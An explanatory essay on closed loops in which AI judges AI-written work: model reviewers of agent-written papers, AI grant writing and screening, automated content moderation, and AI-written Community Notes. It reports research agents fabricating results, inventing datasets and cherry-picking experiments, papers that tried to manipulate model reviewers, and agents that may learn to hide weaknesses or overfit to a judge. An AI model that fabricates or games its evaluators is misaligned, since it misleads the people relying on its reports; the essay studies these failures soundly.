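Gemini couldn't rate a paper above 6. If its ratings were nearly always higher than the experts', the experts' average for these 79 papers was at most about 3.3, well below the cutoff of 4 that they had all passed. Luck in the models' ratings would account for some of that gap. The experts didn't rate the other 174 papers, so we can't tell from the data how many good ones the models rejected.

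In one review, Gemini called a paper "technically flawless". The human expert thought that the experiments were either unfinished or cherry-picked.

Submitters reported that AI had done at least 95 percent of the work at every stage for about 23 percent of submissions and 15 percent of accepted papers. That implies an acceptance rate of roughly 12 percent for these papers and 21 percent for the rest. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that people tended to be more involved in the better work, but with so few papers the difference could be due to chance.

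An automated check found at least one possibly invented reference in 56 percent of submissions. Another check found attempts to manipulate the model reviewers in two papers, and the conference accepted neither paper.

In August 2026, the Agents4Science home page, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), still listed only the conference's first edition. But others have taken the idea further. In *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, Torres (2026) describes MoltJournal, a preprint server where agents submit, review and revise papers. Agents earn the right to publish by writing reviews that an editor finds adequate.

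### Good reviews for experiments nobody ran

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a closed loop of research and review. They gave a research agent, built on the DeepSeek models R1 and V3, the keywords from each of 100 ICLR papers on ten topics. The agent came up with an idea, designed experiments and wrote a paper. Because running the experiments would have been expensive, the agent predicted the results. Li and colleagues capped the predicted improvement at what the matching human paper had reported.

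The study first appeared in October 2025. A later version used newer models as reviewers, and all three preferred the AI-written papers.

| Reviewer | Average score, human and AI papers | Acceptance rate, human and AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 and 5.77 | 47 and 56 percent |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 and 5.86 | 49 and 71 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 and 5.79 | 47 and 71 percent |

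The AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers whose experiments were never run. A preference for their own model's writing is unlikely to be the main cause, because the DeepSeek reviewer favoured the DeepSeek-written papers by less than the GPT-5.5 reviewer did.

Thirteen people with graduate training then compared 15 pairs of papers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the human paper in 57 percent of judgments and the AI paper in 33 percent, and called the rest ties. With two judgments per pair, that is 17 judgments against 10, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Li and colleagues chose the pairs where the models' judgments most favoured the AI paper, so people and models probably disagree less over the whole set. But if people judged the papers as the models did, a preference for the AI papers should have been easiest to see in these pairs.

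The models also gave lower scores to papers about limitations and risks, such as studies of bias or of attacks on AI systems. These papers scored 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than matched papers that proposed a new method and had the same score from human reviewers. Li and colleagues suspect this happens because models are trained to give positive responses.

Tone may matter as well as topic. Human-written papers with more negative words in the abstract tended to score lower. AI-written papers with more of these words scored higher, but their tone stayed positive regardless of how many they contained. An author writing for a model reviewer would therefore have a reason to avoid studying failures or to describe them more positively.

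Revision didn't reliably help the human papers on limitations. After five rounds, their average score from GPT-5.5 had fallen from 5.00 to 4.75. Their average from Gemini rose above the acceptance threshold of 6, then fell back to 5.75. In a separate check of revised papers, though, revision had fixed 81 of the 174 problems that could be fixed by editing text, so some of the gains were deserved.

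*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) tested six weaker research systems, which ran mostly on GPT-4o and o3-mini, models from 2024 and early 2025. The systems received outlines based on eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025 and produced 37 manuscripts long enough to review. An automated pipeline with three review models accepted ten of them.

Three people then reviewed each of the ten accepted papers and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59 percent of their reviews. (The abstract can be read as saying that 59 percent of the accepted papers had this problem, which isn't possible with ten papers.) One accepted paper still had placeholders for the names of the dataset and metrics. No human reviewed the 27 rejected manuscripts, so the pipeline may still have picked the better ones.

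People who see only the text can miss fabrication too. One of the six systems, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running any experiments, so any new results it reports are invented. Reviewers knew that AI had written its papers, yet they noticed fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33 percent of their reviews. *BadScientist* (2025) studies this weakness in model reviewers that see only the text, using papers that an agent deliberately fabricates.

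### 166 papers with their code and logs

In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave human reviewers much more material. FARS, a research system from the company Analemma, produced 166 papers about AI in 417 hours during its first public run, at about $1,120 each. Nobody intervened during the research, and the company published all the papers, including weak ones and those with negative results.

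In March and April 2026, 55 volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. They used ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. The average rating was 3.17 and the highest was 6. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only two averaged 6, which required a 6 from every reviewer.

The volunteers, who could check each paper against its code, logs and raw output, recorded integrity violations in 39 of the 140 papers. They reported badly designed experiments in 23 percent of reviews, invented methods or baselines in 8 percent, and fabricated results in 7 percent. The system traced the numbers in each draft back to the saved results, which was meant to prevent some of these problems.

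Tang and colleagues also had a model called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer score the papers. Its average score was 5.00, compared with 3.23 from human reviewers. But only 2 percent of the papers scored 6 or higher with the model, compared with 11 percent with human reviewers, though most of that 11 percent had just one human reviewer.

A model reviewer that scores too high can still rank papers usefully. Tang and colleagues used the same reviewer to compare FARS with six earlier systems, and FARS came first by almost a point. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a reviewer built on o4-mini, a 2025 model, predicted ICLR decisions with 69 percent accuracy when accepted and rejected papers counted equally. The comparable figure for people was 66 percent, but on a different set of papers. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) found that in four of five research tasks, agents that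 did better on the task also tended to get higher AI review scores for their papers. Scores were also higher with newer models, but the paper warned that agents could overfit to the reviewer.

The choice of judge can affect the verdict more than the papers do. *RECLAIM* (2026) cites a study of a system called AI-Researcher in which AI judges rated 14 to 82 percent of the system's papers comparable to the human originals, depending on the judging model.

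Baumann and colleagues' point that AI reviewers resemble each other more than human reviewers do also seems to hold outside AI conferences. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms in two AI reviews overlapped by 21 percent on average, compared with 3 percent for two human reviews.

These problems make it hard to interpret claims about the newest systems. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 027* that papers by Google's ScientistTwo, released in September 2026, get higher scores from AI reviewers than human papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. But Li and colleagues' AI-written papers also outscored human ones, even though no experiments had been run for them. ScientistTwo does run its experiments, and its papers may well be better than those of earlier systems.

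### Checking the work itself

Some flaws can't be detected by reading the paper. Suppose an agent tries 20 equally good methods, and chance typically moves each one's test score by about 1 point. The best will look nearly 2 points better than average. If the agent writes up only that one, the paper can claim an improvement that isn't real even though every number in it is correct.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found that two widely used research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, favour experiments with strong test scores. The systems also sometimes made up datasets, or used only part of the data provided, without mentioning it in the paper. When Luo and colleagues had a language model audit the systems' work for such flaws, it was right 51 percent of the time when given only the paper and 74 percent when also given the logs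 and code. They recommend that conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a similar test in which automated checkers with access to logs caught nearly all the failures researchers planted in how experiments were run. The checkers were worse at noticing when a paper didn't match its code. An author could also have a model invent the logs, so rerunning the code is a safer check.

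*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises the results of the largest trial of agents reviewing agents, which took place in 2026. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed each other's work. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. They also founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for under $53.

The journal's text-only referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. If referees treat a weakness the same way whether or not the author admits it, agents that revise to satisfy them could learn to stop admitting weaknesses.

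A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had labelled major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 labelled minor. Running the scripts therefore identified which criticisms mattered, which the labels did only roughly.

It didn't fix the agents' reasoning about their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 percent treated this as proof that there was no effect.

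Human research often fails such checks too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2018 study in which researchers asked for the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26 percent.

Mathematics has the strongest form of checking. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, a program verifies that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The quality of the writing and the author's reputation don't affect the result. By November 2026, AI had produced a formally verified proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis (GRH), a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, but no human yet understood the proof. Torres reports that mathematicians have organised the GRH Polymath project to turn it into a proof people can read. They can trust the result before they understand it, whereas a text reviewer has to follow an argument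 to judge it.

The program checks only the formal statement it receives. Suppose a paper claims that a result holds for all whole numbers, but the formal version covers only even ones. The program would accept a correct proof of the weaker statement, and someone would still have to notice the difference. Torres describes such a gap in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication, where the Lean version doesn't fully match the theorem in the paper.

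Few fields can check results as cheaply as machine learning. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A journal could rerun a small machine learning experiment before accepting a paper, but it couldn't repeat a clinical trial.

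## Grant applications written and triaged with AI

A grant application describes work that nobody has done yet, so its reviewers have to judge from the text and the applicant's past work whether the plan would succeed. They can't test it the way a reviewer who doubts a machine learning paper can, by asking for the code and rerunning it.

Funders also have fixed budgets, whereas a conference that receives more good papers can accept more of them. If a funder can pay for only 100 projects, anything that helps one applicant win a grant makes another lose.

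AI may not save researchers any time overall on grant applications, because making them quicker to write can attract more applicants. Imagine that a grant is worth 500 hours of work to anyone who wins it, an application takes 50 hours, and all applicants have an equal chance. Applying makes sense as long as there are no more than 10 applicants per grant. If a chatbot cuts the work to 25 hours, the limit rises to 20. If that many people apply, they spend a total of 500 hours per grant, the same as 10 applicants did before, and reviewers have twice as many applications to read.

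### Why applications are rising

The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA) are EU programmes that pay for researchers' training and moves between countries. Applications for their postdoctoral fellowships rose 65 percent in a year, from 10,360 to 17,066, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025). The Commission funded 9.6 percent of the applications it evaluated. Its *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026) reports that the next call drew 21,627 applications for about 1,600 places, which implies a success rate of about 7.4 percent.

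AI may not be the main cause. Researchers already had chatbots in 2024, so access to them can't explain the jump in 2025, though better models may have contributed. Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* instead points to science funding cuts and an immigration crackdown in the US, and to the EU's "Choose Europe" campaign to attract researchers, but says nobody can be sure. Comparing applicants already in Europe with those in the US would help separate these causes from AI.

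Proposals for MSCA Doctoral Networks rose by 20 percent to 1,939, according to MSCA-GLOPOL's *European Commission Announces Submission Figures for MSCA Doctoral Networks 2026 Call* (2026). People looking for jobs abroad are a less obvious explanation for this growth, because groups of organisations apply together.

In the UK, scarcer money accounts for at least as much of the competition as extra applications do. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, rose by more than 80 percent in seven years while the number of grants halved. The extra applications alone would have cut the success rate by about 44 percent, and the loss of grants alone by 50 percent. Together they cut it by about 72 percent. Some of the growth in applications came before ChatGPT, and scarcity can itself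 produce applications, because rejected applicants apply again. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, likewise attributes the competition partly to AI and partly to tighter finances.

UKRI responded in 2026 with eight changes to how it assesses applications. Its plans include limiting demand, reforming peer review and using AI to help panels decide faster, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). The EU increased funding, which will support more than 700 additional researchers across the two MSCA programmes, according to the European Commission's *Over €210 million boost for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions* (2026). In the simple example above, extra grants would attract more applicants until the odds of winning one were as bad as before.

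### Six applications a year

The most direct evidence that AI increases the number of grant applications comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had enabled principal investigators, the researchers who lead projects, to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. It therefore limited each investigator to six applications per calendar year, including resubmissions and renewals, starting with those due on 25 September 2025.

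The limit affects only 1.3 percent of applicants, according to Ground News' *NIH Warns Researchers to Avoid AI in Grant Applications*, so it can stop extreme cases without reducing the total much. If 13 of 1,000 researchers would have sent ten applications each and the rest two each, the limit would remove 52 of 2,104 applications, or 2.5 percent. The limit is harder to get around than arXiv's monthly cap because it also covers researchers who lead a project jointly, so they can't take turns submitting. A laboratory could still name a junior colleague as the investigator.

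Under the same notice, NIH won't treat an application as the applicant's original idea if AI "substantially developed" it or any section of it. The notice allows limited help from AI but doesn't define the limit. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires investigators to certify that they have complied. NIH also plans to use detectors, which have trouble telling polished text from generated text. If NIH detects AI after the award, it can suspend or end the grant, so a detector's mistake could lose an investigator their funding.

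### Whether AI writing wins grants

*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) studied funded and rejected proposals from two large American universities, for projects due to start between 2023 and 2025. It estimated how much of each proposal a model had written, then compared proposals by the same investigator, controlling for field, year and the amount requested. At NIH, proposals at the 75th percentile of AI involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those at the 25th. At the National Science Foundation, which funds research in most other fields, the study found no significant link.

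Comparing each investigator's proposals with one another rules out the explanation that better scientists use more AI. But the same person may put more work into their most promising proposal, including more polishing with a chatbot, so the 4 points may not all be due to AI. Even if they were, the advantage would disappear once everyone used AI equally well, because the number of grants is fixed.

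The advantage could come from better ideas or only from better presentation. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) searched 221,425 grant abstracts from NIH, the National Science Foundation and UKRI for words that models overuse. All the projects had won funding, so the data can't show whether AI text helped them win.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared the ideas in more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with those that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The six models that wrote the proposals were given the literature up to 2025. They often chose similar tasks and methods to the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approach. Experts who didn't know which work was AI-generated rated the AI proposals closest to the human work on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. They gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas matched no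 human paper, so the models' most unusual ideas were probably not overlooked opportunities.

The comparison favours people, because the human ideas had already led to finished papers, while many real grant proposals fail. Still, a funder should worry if AI improves a proposal's presentation more than its chance of success, because presentation then becomes a worse guide to which projects will work.

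### Models that reject proposals

Funders have mostly kept individual reviewers from using AI. NIH in 2023 and UKRI in 2024 told reviewers not to assess applications with generative AI, partly to keep applicants' ideas confidential. But a funder can still run its own model on applications before reviewers see them.

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish non-profit, uses AI to screen biomedical research proposals. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* (2024) describes a pilot in which an algorithm looked for immature projects and suggested to a human which ones to remove. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* covers a later round, in which three algorithms trained on successful past applications flagged 122 of 714 proposals. Two human reviewers reinstated 46, and the foundation rejected the other 76. It sent the remaining 638 proposals to specialists and funded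 34.

The human reviewers therefore overruled the models on 38 percent of the flagged proposals. The models' true error rate could be higher or lower, because the reviewers can be wrong too and may have deferred to the models. For the foundation, the serious mistake is rejecting a project that would have won. If the 76 rejected proposals had been as strong as the rest, about four of them would have been funded. They were probably weaker, but finding out would require sending some of them to specialists anyway. Checking whether any of the 46 reinstated proposals won would be an easier first step.

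The savings look modest. Under the "la Caixa" Foundation's 2026 rules, three or four specialists read each proposal, so rejecting 76 would save 228 to 304 full reviews. But two people had to check each of 122 proposals, adding 244 shorter checks. Science|Business reports that the foundation's evaluators are sceptical.

Applicants could also learn to exploit such a screen. If a chatbot can make a proposal for an immature project read like one that was funded before, the models will flag fewer proposals even though the projects are no better.

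In September 2026, CRANE, the organiser of a cybersecurity call funded by UKRI, went further and used AI to reject half of the applications before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that, after a backlash, CRANE had said it would look at all the applications again.

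No funder is publicly known to run a closed loop, and this is the closest any has come. Some applicants probably used AI too, but nobody has reported how many. CRANE backed down before applicants could start tailoring their applications to the model.

### How well models judge proposals

A model can help with simple checks. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, tested a system based on GPT-4 and found it most reliable on basic eligibility, such as whether an application included the required parts.

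Judging whether the research would work is harder. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to separate sound research proposals from unsound ones and compared their answers with experts' judgments. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, caught only 5 percent of the unsound proposals. A stricter prompt raised that to 56 percent but also led the model to reject about a quarter of the sound ones. A funder using this model could change which proposals get rejected just by rewording the prompt.

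*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well newer models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt confident and scored one at least two points above the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the higher-scored proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

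With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so Fable 5 was barely better than chance and most other models were no better. Those others included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents, so their skill at other work did not clearly carry over to judging proposals.

Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the poor results. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals appeared in reverse order. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. They could similarly reward grant applicants who repeat the wording of a funder's call for proposals.

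In a screen that rejects half of all applications, as CRANE's did, a model that picks the better of two random proposals 60 percent of the time would reject about 29 percent of the best tenth. At 77 percent accuracy, it would reject about 3 percent. These are rough estimates that assume merit and the model's scores follow a joint normal distribution. Real screening could be easier than TASTE, because some real applications are obviously weak, or harder, because TASTE leaves out close calls.

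Researchers in the TASTE study agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before the discussions and the filtering for confidence. The 77 percent therefore describes how people do on the clearest pairs. A human panel choosing between similar proposals may also be close to guessing.

### Limits, outlines, track records and lotteries

A funder can limit how many proposals each researcher submits, rather than look for cheaper ways to judge a growing number of them. A limit as loose as NIH's doesn't affect most researchers. A limit of one application a year would remove far more proposals and make each one more informative, because researchers would have to choose their best idea. But it would favour large laboratories, where several people can each submit one, over a single researcher with several good ideas.

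Asking for a short outline first saves applicants time. With about 10.5 applicants per grant, as in the 2025 MSCA round, and 50 hours per application, researchers spend about 520 hours for every grant awarded. If everyone first wrote a 10-hour outline and only the best quarter spent another 40 hours on a full proposal, the total would fall to about 210 hours. But an outline is also the easiest part for a chatbot to write, and it gives reviewers less detail to help them spot a bad plan. Outlines therefore favour applicants with an appealing idea over those whose strength is careful planning.

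Judging track records takes even less of applicants' time, and a chatbot can't invent ten years of published work. But this favours established researchers, much as employers' reliance on credentials favours experienced applicants. Asking for evidence that a project is ready to start has a similar effect. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares a study of news systems in a little-studied language with a study of a popular English-language system, for which data and preliminary results already exist. A panel could reasonably call the second study more feasible, but if panels always choose on that basis, the language in the first will remain little studied.

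In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals, fund the outstanding ones and draw lots among the rest. If reviewers can barely tell the middle proposals apart, a draw loses little accuracy and saves them the effort of ranking. It also helps newcomers, who would lose a close comparison of track records. Further polishing doesn't improve a proposal's chances once it is in the draw, though applicants would still use AI to get it there.

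A lottery without a limit on applications would reward mass submission. If each proposal in the draw has a 10 percent chance of winning a grant, someone with 40 proposals has about a 99 percent chance of winning at least one. NIH's limit of six applications would reduce that to 47 percent.

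## Platforms where AI moderates AI-written posts

When a social media platform removes a post, the user can have a chatbot reword it and try again within a minute, whereas a researcher whose grant application fails may wait a year for the next call.

Employers and funders look for the best few submissions, whereas a moderation system looks for posts that break a rule, such as scams or hate speech. Posts don't have to be good or compete with each other, so any number can pass. The system judges millions of posts and often has to decide on each within seconds.

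### From classifier to appeal

A typical system works in stages. A small, fast model called a classifier scores every new post for how likely it is to break a rule. The platform immediately removes posts with very high scores and publishes those with low scores. A slower, more expensive language model compares the posts in between with the written policy and passes the hardest cases to a person. If a user appeals against a removal, a person or another model reviews the decision. Users in the EU can also take the dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) lists removed posts and suspended accounts among the disputes it accepts.

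Language models are taking over much of the reviewing that people used to do. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, cites a *Financial Times* report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026. Meta aimed to automate at least 90 percent in some categories by the end of the year. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

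TikTok said that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 had been confirmed as correct, Social Media Today reports. At the same rate, about 2.3 million of the 98 million automated removals in the following six months would have been mistakes.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish such error rates. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the EU's public database, to which the platforms had sent 630 million moderation decisions. These are some of the figures the platforms gave for their automated systems:

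| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 percent | 96 percent | 52 percent |
| Instagram | 100 percent | 97 percent | 73 percent |
| TikTok | 91.8 percent | 97.6 percent | 93.8 percent |
| X | 98.8 percent | 99.8 percent | 98.7 percent |
| YouTube, without ads | 98.9 percent | 86.4 percent | 0.15 percent |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flagged. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave acceptable posts alone, so when violations are rare it can be high even if the system misses many of them. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules. A system with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly remove about 22 acceptable posts, yet its accuracy would be 99.95 percent.

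Taken literally, YouTube's reported recall means that its system caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. YouTube may have calculated recall differently from the other platforms, since it reported recall of almost 100 percent for ads.

Platforms use the database's labels for automation and synthetic media inconsistently. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, although it made almost all of them on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram marked none of theirs as fully automated, but their reports described extensive automation. X applied the synthetic media label to almost all of its 218,000 records, while TikTok never used it. The records therefore don't show how many of the removed posts were written by AI.

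### How much of the text comes from AI

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026. The estimate comes from running a detector on pages from successive crawls and correcting for the detector's error rates. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

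Estimates of how much social media content is AI-generated vary widely. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a study that ran a trained detector on 982,000 Reddit posts and classed about 2.5 percent as AI-generated, compared with roughly 40 percent of news contributions on Medium and Quora. The Reddit posts dated from January 2022 to July 2024, and about a third of that period was before ChatGPT's release.

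*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 estimate that more than 40 percent of long LinkedIn posts are AI-generated. For their own study, the researchers scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts with EditLens, a detector that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how heavily AI shaped a text. They excluded posts of fewer than 50 words because these give the detector too little to judge. Many product reviews and comments are shorter than that, so AI-written ones are much harder to count.

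Wu and colleagues also found that a post scoring 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts got about 1.5 percent more reactions and comments. Most of that difference was associated with AI-assisted posts being longer and having fewer links. As with grant proposals, authors may use more AI on the posts they care about most. Still, readers on LinkedIn don't seem to punish AI writing enough to discourage it.

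It is less clear that AI makes people post more. Authors whose AI scores rose during the study posted 10.7 percent more often in its second half, but those whose scores fell also posted 4.5 percent more often.

### Tests on hate speech

Language models tend to prefer AI-written product descriptions to human ones. If moderation models had the same preference, they might treat a rule-breaking post more leniently when AI wrote it.

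The available tests don't settle this. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) measured how well moderation models recognise hate speech, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. OpenAI's omni-Moderation scored 0.94 on text from GPT-3.5, 0.66 on text from GPT-4 and 0.52 on text by people. *HateBench* (2025), the study it builds on, also found that detectors performed worse on text from newer language models.

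But the human texts came from a separate dataset, and they may have been harder to classify. An F1 score also doesn't show whether a model missed hateful posts or flagged innocent ones. A better test would compare verdicts on the same human posts before and after a model reworded them.

Some weaknesses of AI moderators depend more on a post's content than on its author. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that language models used as moderators had trouble with subtle hate speech, implicit bias, and groups underrepresented in their training data.

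### Fourteen tries

Suppose a moderation system catches 95 percent of rule-breaking posts, and someone keeps submitting new versions of a scam. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that the system catches all of the first 14 is

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49

so there is about an even chance that at least one gets through. A system that catches 99 percent raises the number of tries needed for an even chance to 69, but a chatbot can write 69 versions almost as easily as 14.

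Real attempts aren't independent, because all the versions promote the same scam and the same model judges them. A system that catches the first will probably catch the second. In the extreme case, it would always catch 95 percent of scams and never the other 5 percent, so fourteen tries would have the same 5 percent chance of success as one. But the poster can also learn something from each removal about what the system flags, and use it to improve the next version. The true figure could therefore be lower or higher than one half.

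Limits on accounts raise the scammer's costs more reliably. Suppose the platform closes an account after catching three of its posts, and attempts are independent again. Each account would then get an average of 0.16 scam posts through before it closed, so the scammer would need about six accounts per published post. If an account costs $1 to set up, each successful post costs about $6, however cheap the writing is. This works only while accounts remain harder to get than text.

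Platforms already act against accounts on a large scale. Meta (2026) reported in December that it had removed more than 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. The removals weren't aimed at AI-written text, but acting against accounts doesn't depend on recognising who or what wrote a message.

Honest users collect strikes too. Someone who posts 1,000 times, with a 0.1 percent chance of a wrongful removal each time, has about an 8 percent chance of getting at least three strikes. People who write in a dialect the system keeps misreading will lose their accounts much more often.

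### Who bears false removals

Meta says that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. These averages may hide large differences between languages. Employees told the *Guardian* that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also said that some teams had shrunk by half and that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected.

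When Meta (2026) announced the newer systems in March, it said people would keep a key role in appeals against account closures. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users could often appeal only to more AI. If the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first, an appeal to it may do little good.

Appeals succeed fairly often in the EU. Platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through internal appeals, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). Independent bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, though they reviewed only about 1,800 disputes.

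A platform can reverse a large share of appeals even when few of its removals are mistakes, because people mostly appeal when they think they were right. Suppose 24 of every 1,000 removals are mistakes, as in TikTok's figures. If all 24 affected users appeal, along with 56 users whose posts were correctly removed, the platform will reverse 30 percent of the appeals. Mistaken removals never appear in the statistics if the users don't know how to appeal.

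Even a quick reversal of a suspension can come too late. Wallace reports that Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action in October 2026. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that its security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts. Both explanations suggest that Meta was checking how the account behaved rather than what it said, and such checks can catch legitimate groups that use AI tools or suddenly become busy.

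Well-known users have other ways to get help. In Brazil that month, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court about restrictions on its posts, and the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay a daily fine. Meta denied favouring either side and blamed technical errors. It told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, a guarantee that a shopkeeper who loses a page does not have.

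### Notes by AI, votes by people

On X's Community Notes, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting models write notes too, leaving the rating to people, and training the models on those ratings.

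X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that, early on, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that eight accounts wrote 50.3 percent of them in the first three weeks of May 2026.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, describes the company's Community Writer, which produced 52 percent of the notes shown in June 2026. A year after the launch, the number of notes shown per day had risen by 86 percent.

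R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 18.0 percent of AI-written notes from September 2025 to March 2026, compared with 8.9 percent of human-written ones. But people can write notes on any post, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, where a note is more likely to be wanted.

For a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones, the opposite of R Street's result. The AI notes usually came later and so received fewer ratings, which makes it harder for a note to be shown. Among volunteers who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. This advantage was largest among politically moderate raters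 and shrank towards both extremes, especially on the right.

The rules make repeated low-quality attempts costly. A new AI writer has to pass automated checks on 50 trial notes, and its daily limit then depends on its *hit rate*:

(notes shown − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes that count

A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500. The Community Writer checks early ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, but deleted notes still count in the total, so a writer can't improve its record by removing its failures. A run of bad notes reduces how many it can submit later, whereas a spammer on an ordinary platform gains from every extra attempt until the account closes.

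The feedback from raters creates a risk of evaluator exploitation. X trained one of the Community Writer's models on what people had found helpful, and a model trained this way may learn to write notes that sound fair, whether or not they are true. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97 percent of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes. Checking a random sample of recent AI notes against independent evidence would show whether highly rated notes are still accurate.

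The system also depends on volunteers having time to rate notes. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X can show it, and more than half of the undecided notes in June had fewer than ten. R Street counted 304 ratings for every AI note shown and 908 for every human note shown, so AI notes use volunteers' time more efficiently. But an AI writer can produce hundreds of notes a day, and people still have to read each one before it can be shown.

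## Models trained against a model judge

X's Community Writer learned partly from people's ratings of earlier notes. Training a language model this way can take hundreds of thousands of ratings, so developers often have a second model supply them. The resulting closed loop is much faster than any in hiring or publishing, because each rating changes the model that writes the text and not just one piece of text.

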